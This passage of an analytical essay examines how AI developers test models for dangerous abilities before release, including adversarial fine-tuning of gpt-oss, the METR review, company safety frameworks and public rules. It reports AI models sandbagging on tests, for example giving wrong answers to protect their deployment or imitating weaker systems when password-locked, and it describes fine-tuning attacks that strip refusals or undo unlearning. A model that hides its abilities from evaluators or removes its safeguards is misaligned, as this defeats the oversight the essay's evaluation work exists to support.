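Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve to their results and estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. They think a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching public code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would deter attacks on a live system, where defenders might notice. The estimate is only rough because it extends the curve far beyond the data. OpenAI ran just 16 attempts per challenge in its main tests.

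### METR's review and the unpublished line

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Its changes included adding TroubleshootingBench and more training data on debugging protocols.

METR made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, although the table in METR's account adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. Some of the changes made a real difference to the results. For example, an early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

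The remaining urgent recommendation was that OpenAI should state clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or why. It replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

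OpenAI argues that the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below High. The published tests give outsiders reasonable evidence for the first claim, but outsiders can't check the second. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests protocol debugging. The conclusion that both models were below High therefore depends heavily on how much weight OpenAI gave to that skill.

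One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because, it said, no other test provided the same evidence. Without ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench would have been the only test in the table on which gpt-oss fell clearly short of the experts. OpenAI describes the 36.4% baseline on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, but has not published how much weight it gives that threshold.

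The review had other limits. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had it remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review is evidence about the quality of the tests and does not endorse the decision to release the weights.

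### Rival models without the same training

OpenAI didn't apply malicious fine-tuning to DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen. It therefore compared a near-worst-case version of gpt-oss with models that attackers could also have made more dangerous.

This error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's question, because training the rivals in the same way would probably have raised their scores and narrowed gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues make this point and ran two partial checks. In one, they compared the released gpt-oss with the rivals, all without a browser, and found that on most tests another open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well. In the other, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to see how much a browser might add to an open model.

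Test scores may not capture everything a new model adds. According to its model card, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a rival with the same scores needs far more hardware, gpt-oss gives more people access to the same abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models could differ in ease of use and fine-tuning in ways they didn't measure.

The missing training is a bigger problem for the first question. If every leading open-weight model could come close to High after fine-tuning, each new release would seem to add little risk over the last, but a series of small steps could still take open models past the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, but its finding that rivals score about as well would offer little reassurance if nobody knows what those rivals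 can do when fine-tuned.

### A later attacker with more money or better methods

OpenAI's test also did not cover anyone with more resources than its assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights, which other people then train further. METR was not asked to consider such a case.

A seven-figure budget is generous compared with most experiments in this field, some of which needed only a few dozen training steps. But OpenAI's assessment covered attack methods as they stood in mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum advises treating test results as valid for a limited time. That works for a chat service, which the company can test again and withdraw, but it is much less useful for weights that people have already downloaded.

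Some of the obstacles OpenAI found may also be temporary. The cybersecurity model failed mostly because it was a poor agent, and Wallace and colleagues list better tools, teams of cooperating models and larger training sets as improvements they did not fully explore. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that expertise is a fragile barrier because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering that fine-tuning requires. Someone who couldn't have repeated OpenAI's procedure in 2025 might later manage it with an AI system's help.

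A later attacker, though, would have little reason to start from gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so attackers can soon download something better. This limits the harm that could result if OpenAI underestimated what people would eventually do with gpt-oss. It also means that each later model needs its own test, because the test on gpt-oss doesn't show how dangerous its successors could be.

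### What developers have done since

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. The technical reports for most of its competitors did not mention any tampering tests. Another developer may have published such a test since then.

Outside researchers have done some of this testing after release. In *TAMPERBENCH* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones and editing the model's internal representations. They tried 40 settings for each attack, or about 360 attempts per model, and scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly it complied.

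Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that cut a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, to exclude those that merely broke the model. Each of the 21 models still reached at least 0.74 under some attack. Five were versions of Llama 3 with defences against tampering, including circuit-breaking and TAR, which earlier experiments had also overcome. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

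This is strong evidence that the first part of OpenAI's procedure is easy to carry out on any open-weight model, and a refusal rate measured before release is a poor predictor of how often the model will refuse attackers. It is not evidence that the models are dangerous, because TamperBench measures whether a model complies with a harmful request, and a model can comply convincingly even when it lacks the knowledge to fulfil the request.

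Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues come closer to measuring capability in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and tested the models' dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before and after. The difference grew with model size. Refusals therefore hide more in larger models, so the developers of larger models have the most reason to test a version without refusals. Both groups have published their tools, so even a developer without OpenAI's resources could run such a test before a release. The specialist training would still be expensive, though for gpt-oss it mattered less than the rest.

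The clearest sign of change came in November 2026, when Tse and colleagues published their framework. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models. They treat adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary test before releasing a frontier open-weight model. They also say developers should set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively than for closed models, because they can't add safeguards after release. It matters that a company that publishes its own weights has endorsed this, but recommending the test doesn't show that the company has run it.

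No public account describes a developer cancelling or altering an open-weight release because of what fine-tuning revealed. The nearest case is gpt-oss. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the models needed more safety tests. Those tests may have affected the timing of the release, but OpenAI released the weights after the results came back below High. The reviewers' recommendations changed the experiments and the reporting. By early 2026, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

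OpenAI has since shown that it will drop a model over test results. In September 2026, it scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models, not because fine-tuning had uncovered a dangerous ability (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

Deciding whether to release an open-weight model may soon become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) classed a whole family of closed models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by no more than a year, one with comparable abilities should be available by about July 2027. Its developer could not argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that the fine-tuned model is less capable than a closed model that is itself below the High threshold.

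## What company frameworks and public rules count

OpenAI chose to fine-tune gpt-oss adversarially before releasing it. Another developer has to do something similar only if it has promised to or a public rule requires it. OpenAI's promises are in its Preparedness Framework, Google's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The most relevant public rules are the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and a US executive order that is no longer in force.

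| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Fine-tuning in capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025 | An example of suitable testing if the weights will be released |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Not named, but could fall under "other augmentations" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 2026 | No method prescribed |
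| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that sign it | One of the listed methods |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | No method prescribed |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Covered models that "could be easily modified" to be dangerous |

Version 2 appears to be the latest OpenAI has published, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another.

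The testing provisions in these rules do not mention activation steering or random noise in the weights, so a developer has to decide whether broader phrases about attackers or good testing cover these techniques.

### Whose efforts the tests should match

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). They should also account for the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI will release. This wording supports the fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss, but it doesn't specify the training data, the budget, or whether testers should try to teach the model anything new.

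When only OpenAI will hold the weights, the same wording requires no fine-tuning beyond what is needed to stop refusals. But if OpenAI later offers fine-tuning for an existing model or releases its weights, it must reassess the model when the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

Theft is harder to account for when testers consider only the expected access to a model. OpenAI requires strong security for models that reach High, partly to prevent theft of the weights. Suppose a closed model tests below High but would reach it after fine-tuning. Testers who consider only expected access have no clear reason to fine-tune it, so they may never find this out. The framework then doesn't require strong security, even though a thief could fine-tune the stolen weights to reach High.

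OpenAI's 2025 update also affected models that the company fine-tunes itself. Under version 2, once OpenAI has found a model to be below High, it ordinarily needs no further safety measures when it fine-tunes that model, distils it into another model or quantises it (stores its weights less precisely), unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

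This saves OpenAI from retesting every minor update, but the company may have no reason to suspect a rise in capability until it runs the tests. In the contest Taylor and colleagues described, one demonstration restored the hidden abilities of a model that the investigators had judged fit for release. Quantising also deserves some caution because, in earlier research, rounding a model's weights brought back knowledge it had supposedly unlearned.

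Google's evaluators try to assess the systems that people will "likely" produce with a model, using scaffolding, more computing power for each answer and other additions suited to the threat. This standard could leave out a dangerous modification that is possible but improbable. If Google thought there was a one in twenty chance that anyone would fine-tune a model into a dangerous version, that version would not be likely, however much harm it could do. OpenAI's wording would include it if the attacker in the threat model could produce it.

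Google concludes that its evaluations should be conservative, because outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than its own evaluators do. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than Google to elicit it. For this ability, it may also consider how much its models have sped up its own work. That is evidence of what a model contributes in practice, but it wouldn't reveal an ability that the model withheld both in tests and at work.

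Google also checks new versions of a model after post-training runs, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. A narrow gain in a dangerous subject might not affect those scores. Google may add shorter versions of its dangerous-capability tests, which would be more likely to detect such a gain.

### From a 1% rule to arguments about risk

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, answered this question much more precisely than either company does now. Under that policy, a model reached the ASL-3 danger threshold if it already had certain dangerous abilities or could gain them through further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompting, with the best methods Anthropic knew of. In the notation used earlier, E contained every known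 method below that cost limit.

Anthropic wanted the threshold to describe a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safety training by fine-tuning. A model also met the threshold if it was dangerous at any stage of training, such as before it learned to refuse. Read literally, this rule would cover a model that had dangerous knowledge until its developer applied unlearning at the end of training.

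The 1% limit was easy to state, but it tied the attacker's budget to the developer's, and an attacker doesn't have more money because a model was more expensive to train. The limit would have been about $42,000 for gpt-oss-120b, which cost an estimated $4.2 million to train, and $5 million for a model that cost $500 million. The rule also counted any method under the limit, so it didn't distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one.

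Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would stop offering a model to new customers if it discovered after deployment that it had under-elicited the model. It would also check existing uses for serious risks and, in an emergency, add the minimum safeguards needed to continue. Anthropic didn't expect to have to withdraw the model in most cases, because it tested for danger with a safety margin.

Anthropic did not always meet its own standard in the policy's first year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step and best-of-N (drawing several answers and keeping the best). The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and said it had begun to track such gaps.

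In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the 1% limit with a general duty to match the effort expected of attackers. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough below each threshold.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still set a fairly demanding standard for testers. They had to show that they could not elicit sufficiently useful results, even with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Because they had to assume that attackers could jailbreak the model or steal its weights, they had to test models without safety training. They also had to consider what attackers could gain from scaffolding, expert prompting and fine-tuning.

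The minimum was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It did not include demonstrations of the dangerous task. Training against refusals did not remove the locks that Taylor and colleagues studied, so testers who did only the minimum could still have missed a similar lock.

Anthropic dropped these elicitation criteria in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). The company now publishes Risk Reports, which describe its evaluations and safeguards and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It says it can't yet specify in advance, in much detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, but it promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk.

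The rewrite also changed what Anthropic commits to. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

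Stolen and modified weights now appear mainly in those recommendations. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, a developer should argue that even capable attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights or modifying the model. For models that could automate AI research, the argument should also cover malicious employees who make unauthorised changes. But these passages concern protection after a model has passed a threshold, and include no instruction for testers to compare a modified version's score with the threshold.

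Anthropic kept this approach in version 3.4. The company can still run every test that the 2025 policy described, and its Risk Reports must include the results of its evaluations. But readers can no longer check those tests against a minimum that the company promised beforehand. Outside reviewers could partly make up for this, because Anthropic wants them to understand how evaluations can mislead. But the policy requires Anthropic to commission a review only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated AI research.

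### Safety margins and the burden of proof

Developers can also act before a model reaches the threshold, to allow for abilities they have failed to elicit. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured this margin in "effective compute", which expresses improvements in a model as the increase in training compute that would have produced them. Anthropic aimed for evaluations that would raise an alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

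If C is the dangerous level, a model just below the alarm at one test would have at most

4 × C/6 ≈ 0.67C

at the next, so it would still be a third short. Now suppose that someone finds a better elicitation method in the meantime, worth as much as multiplying the training compute by g. The model stays below the dangerous level only if 4g/6 is less than 1, which means that g has to be below 1.5. A margin that looks generous for training could therefore leave little room for new elicitation methods.

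Nobody has a reliable way to calculate g. For example, there is no standard way to convert a fine-tuning gain from 26% to 66% on WMDP into compute. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins confidently. It dropped the number in version 2.0 of its policy. Under later policies, it retested models after six months of progress in elicitation, using calendar time because it had no better measure. Those policies also allowed some margin for customers modifying a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products and for thieves modifying a stolen copy, though the company described these effects as very difficult to estimate.

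Google uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches one, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it finds that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first setting was too cautious. But if weak elicitation made the model look further away than it was, moving the threshold would reduce the safety margin when Google needed it.

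How a developer handles unclear evidence also matters. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. Similarly, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is more an account of past decisions than a firm promise about future ones.

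Under such a rule, a perturbation can matter without proving that a model is dangerous. If noise or steering greatly raised the model's score on fresh questions, the developer would have to explain the rise or act as if the model had passed the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lists sandbagging as a subject for research and suggests two possible responses. Testers could adopt an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or the company could use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. Either could justify steering or noise in tests of a closed model. The framework doesn't say how to calculate the upper estimate.

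### When other models are just as capable

The companies also differ on how much a rival's model should affect their own safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline it used to measure risk, to avoid a race to the bottom. It now allows arguments based on marginal risk, but if such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both its board and its oversight trust must approve the Risk Report.

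OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

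In each case, the rival's abilities affect what the developer does about a capable model, but the developer still has to find out how capable its own model is.

### Public rules, from "easily modified" to published frameworks

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the earliest of the public rules and addressed modified models directly. Its definition of "dual-use foundation models" included any large general model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent dangerous uses. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found.

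The order didn't define "easily", and the phrase never became a working test. The Commerce Department was supposed to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so nobody had to establish how easily a model could become dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the same idea today. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential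 misusers could do and the model's expected use. The listed examples are fine-tuning, prompting, tools, scaffolding, rate limits and adjusting the model's computing power during the test.

Because fine-tuning is only an example, a signatory could try to comply without it. This would be hard to defend for an open-weight release. If outsiders can neither fine-tune a closed model nor obtain its weights, evaluators might need only prompting, tools and repeated attempts to match what misusers could do.

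The duty to minimise deception could require more, such as changing the weights or activations of a closed model that the developer suspects of sandbagging. What counts as state of the art also changes with the research. Le and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct answers unlocked models about as well as their best steering method, so a developer that can fine-tune on the right task may have little reason to also use steering. If a later method revealed abilities that fine-tuning missed, tests that left it out would be harder to describe as state of the art.

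California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a different approach. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't tell them how to elicit a model's abilities. The computing power a developer spends on fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶ operations that bring a model under the law. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. Neither provision requires a developer to modify a model and test it again.

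What SB 53 requires in practice therefore depends on what each company writes. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to show compliance with both the California law and the EU Code. In it, OpenAI promises appropriate safety margins and repeats that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound. But its description of how it assesses risk omits the Preparedness Framework's example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. The clearest support for tests like those on gpt-oss is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) says that framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

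The two OpenAI documents also define serious harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But both define the level for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats in practically the same way, so a model doesn't reach that level sooner under the legal framework.

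Members of Congress proposed several bills on frontier AI in 2026, but none had become law by early December. No federal law has replaced the revoked order's test of easy modification.

### What companies report doing

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation with the EU Code. It looked at one model from each company:

| Company and model | Repeated attempts | Other methods without retraining | Changes to the weights |
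|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five on long virology questions | Longer reasoning, tools, scaffolding, revised prompts | Helpful-only versions in weapons-related tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve on hacking challenges | Tools, scaffolding, prompting | "Custom post-training", such as helpful-only versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 in hacking tests | Tools, scaffolding, revised prompts | None listed |
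| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None listed | None listed | None listed |

The five companies without entries may have run tests they didn't describe, and at least one, Meta, had publicly declined to sign the Code. The table is still a fair guide to what outsiders could learn about these models. For most of the companies, outsiders could learn nothing about elicitation.

The three leading companies report repeated sampling more clearly than any other change to ordinary use. A model that succeeds at a task on 2% of independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 22% in twelve and 64% in fifty. An evaluator would probably miss such an ability with five attempts and find it with fifty, so scores from tests with different numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable.

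In tests of AI research, Google also divided a time limit of about 32 hours in two ways, giving Gemini either 43 attempts of 45 minutes or 16 attempts of two hours. This is a useful precaution because some tasks benefit from many fresh starts, while others need longer uninterrupted work.

Anthropic and OpenAI commonly change a model's weights to remove refusals, but no company in the comparison reports fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself. OpenAI's "custom post-training" could conceivably include it, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the company's report on GPT-5 doesn't specify which tests used each technique.

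OpenAI trained gpt-oss for dangerous-capability tests, as Anthropic had done with Claude 3, but these cases don't show that either company does this for every leading model.

None of the eight entries includes activation steering in a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic did use steering to study Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment. Its researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognising a test, then checked whether the model behaved worse. This shows that a developer can steer a leading model as part of its checks before release. But the experiment tested the model's inclinations, so it doesn't show whether steering would have raised its score on biology or hacking tasks.

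The models in the comparison are all out of date, and company practice may have changed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own goals. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score from better elicitation would have changed the company's decision.

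## Four rules for what counts, tested on the cases

Developers count the results of some internal perturbations and ignore others, and few have explained why. A good account of "capability" could settle which results to count if it showed whether a model already has an ability that appears only after a perturbation. Philosophers have long worked on this problem for people and ordinary objects, and two of them have extended that work to AI models.

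### What it means to say a model can do something

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to try. In their sense, a model "tries" to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output, so trying doesn't require intentions. An evaluator can check for it by changing the question. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model replies 57. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the reply, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the user has told it to reply 57 to everything, it will also reply 57 to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to the first sum is no evidence that it can add.

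The condition about trying also rules out sandbagged answers as evidence that a model lacks a capability. Harding and Sharadin recommend that the evaluator discard every output that isn't an attempt at the task and judge only the rest. Mistral Large gave wrong answers because correct ones might jeopardize its deployment, so those answers were no evidence that it couldn't do arithmetic. The procedure is harder to apply to Cedar, the locked model that imitated a weaker system. Its wrong answers probably varied with the question just as honest mistakes would, so an evaluator would have accepted them as real attempts. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour won't always show whether a model is trying and that evaluators may have to look inside it.

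Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the sampling procedure and any filters around the model. They identify the model with its architecture and weights, so an unusual sampling procedure doesn't change the model, and any reliable ability that appears was already there. Fine-tuning or noise produces a different model. Steering is harder to classify because it leaves the weights unchanged, but adding a fixed vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing some of them. They regard the boundary between the model and its background conditions as largely a convention, which evaluators should draw wherever it is most useful.

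They still treat success after fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, provided the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training. Anthropic's abandoned 1% limit relied on much the same comparison. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) draws a similar inference from experiments with a few dozen or a few hundred examples. Models fine-tuned on these could often answer new, unrelated questions with some accuracy, most plausibly because their earlier training had already given them roughly the right answers. The experiments covered only questions with two possible answers.

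The definition has a problem when tampering brings out an ability that no prompt does. In experiments by Che and colleagues, prompt attacks hardly changed the score of the best unlearned model, while tampering restored most of what it had lost. Strictly, that model lacks the ability unless some undiscovered prompt would bring it out, but a slightly altered copy has it, and an attacker has no reason to care whether the ability belongs to the original or the copy.

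"Reliably" also needs a number. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a model's chance of success is effectively zero, at least δ (a level that marks dependable ability), or in between, where results are erratic. But δ can be anything above 0 and up to 1, so somebody has to choose it. Harding and Sharadin note that the choice depends on the capability, and that with some harmful ones a single instance may be cause for concern. Defining a capability therefore involves a judgment about harm. For example, a 2% success rate would make a calculator useless, but it may be enough for someone writing software exploits.

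### Packed glass and poisonous berries

On the simplest analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a well-known counterexample, a glass inside thick packing that would not break when struck but seems just as fragile as before. Philosophers say that the packing "masks" the glass's disposition to break. Harding and Sharadin apply masking to a perfect content filter that blocks every dangerous answer. The model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together don't have it.

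Some philosophers reject this description. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, rather than simply when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out this view. The choice of wording matters little for the glass, but the longer wording is better in a safety report, because "this model answers questions about pathogens once someone removes its refusals" makes the reader wonder who could remove them.

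Refusal training, password locks and unlearning are all in the weights, whereas a filter is outside the model, as packing is outside the glass. Philosophers disagree about whether something internal can mask a disposition. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Lauren Ashwell argues that it can, giving the example of a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. The berry is harmless if swallowed whole, but it seems to be poisonous even before it is peeled. Handfield and Bird oppose a similar move in a debate about rule-following. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, they argue that when the interference is fairly permanent and part of the agent, we can't simply assume that a contrary disposition lies underneath. Sungho Choi imagines discovering that every grain of rice contains a deadly compound and its antidote, which nobody can ordinarily separate. It would be odd to start calling rice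 poisonous because of that discovery.

An unlearned model with public weights is more like the berry, since a little fine-tuning is enough to remove its protection. A locked model that no outsider can alter is more like the rice. But the two foods differ mainly in how easily someone can remove their protection, which is what the developer was trying to take into account. The literature also has a counterpart to teaching. A rubber ball will shatter when struck if it is cold enough, but people don't call it fragile, because the cold has changed the ball. That distinction seems right, but a safety officer in a building full of liquid nitrogen would still have to consider the risk of the balls shattering.

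Neither body of work settles what should count toward a danger threshold. A model behind a perfect filter poses little risk while the filter holds, even though it has the ability. If an attacker can easily supply the text that was filtered out of a model's training data, that model may be risky even without the ability. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it, and they leave the second question to another paper. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on what users can do, specifically on how much the model helps novices. A workable rule has to consider who is using the model, what access they have and what it would cost them.

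### The rules and who holds them

Four rules cover most of what developers and researchers have proposed or done. Under the any-change rule, a developer counts the highest score that any change to the model can produce. Nobody seems to support this rule without limits. Che and colleagues come closest, since they would test a model under worse attacks than it is likely to face. The revoked US executive order also came close by covering models that someone could easily modify.

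Under the access rule, the developer counts any capability that an actor in the threat model could bring out with the effort and resources that actor would be willing to spend. This is roughly OpenAI's approach, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says elicitation should match what a motivated bad actor would do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the actor matters because an attacker starts with some of the necessary money, skill and equipment, and the model supplies part of the rest. In 2026, for example, researchers used specially fine-tuned models to design viruses that infect bacteria. Of the nearly 300 designs they made and tested, 16 worked. This took experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so such a model would help a well-equipped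 laboratory far more than a novice.

The access rule is only as definite as the description of the actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one framework that ties elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, and gives it 75% on this point, partly because the framework leaves those resources unspecified. A developer that assumes an attacker with little money or skill will get a reassuring test result. Zhang therefore compares fixing the actor's description before testing to registering an analysis plan before a medical trial, which makes it harder to adjust the method once the results are in.

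The as-deployed rule counts only what the released version shows in ordinary use, with its safeguards in place. Hardly anyone argues for this rule, but a developer that tests nothing else follows it. Che and colleagues say that Meta reported no tampering in its tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 for harmful behaviour, even though it was about to publish the weights.

Under the margin rule, the developer leaves results from perturbed models out of the score but uses them to set a safety margin or to order more tests. METR (2024) suggested a margin to cover later improvements, including those made by malicious outsiders with stolen weights, and ran preliminary experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large it should be. The Google DeepMind paper describes margins measured in effective compute or in months.

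The earlier notation makes the differences exact. Let s(M, e) again be the score of model M after change e, and let c(e) be what that change costs the actor. Let b be the actor's budget, s₀ the score of the unmodified model, g the safety margin and T the score that marks the threshold. The developer has to act under each rule when:

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Any change | The maximum of s(M, e) over every possible e is at least T |
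| Access | The maximum of s(M, e) over every e that the actor can carry out with c(e) ≤ b is at least T |
| As deployed | s₀ ≥ T |
| Margin | s₀ + g ≥ T |

The rules give these results for the earlier cases. "Counts" means only that the higher score is compared with the threshold, not that the model has reached it.

| Case | Any change | Access | As deployed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model that answers dangerous questions once its refusals are gone | Counts | Counts if attackers can jailbreak it | Does not count | Wider margin |
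| A closed, password-locked model that recovers after one demonstration | Counts | Does not count unless someone could learn the password, fine-tune the model or steal it | Does not count | More tests |
| A closed model that holds back on tests and scores higher with noise | Counts | Counts only if the model itself is one of the actors | Does not count | More tests |
| An unlearned open-weight model that recovers after brief fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Wider margin |
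| A filtered open-weight model that recovers after training on about two million tokens | Counts | Counts if attackers can collect the text | Does not count | Wider margin |
| A model that writes a working exploit on 2% of tries | Counts | Counts, because attackers can test each one | Counts as a 2% success rate | Tests with more attempts |
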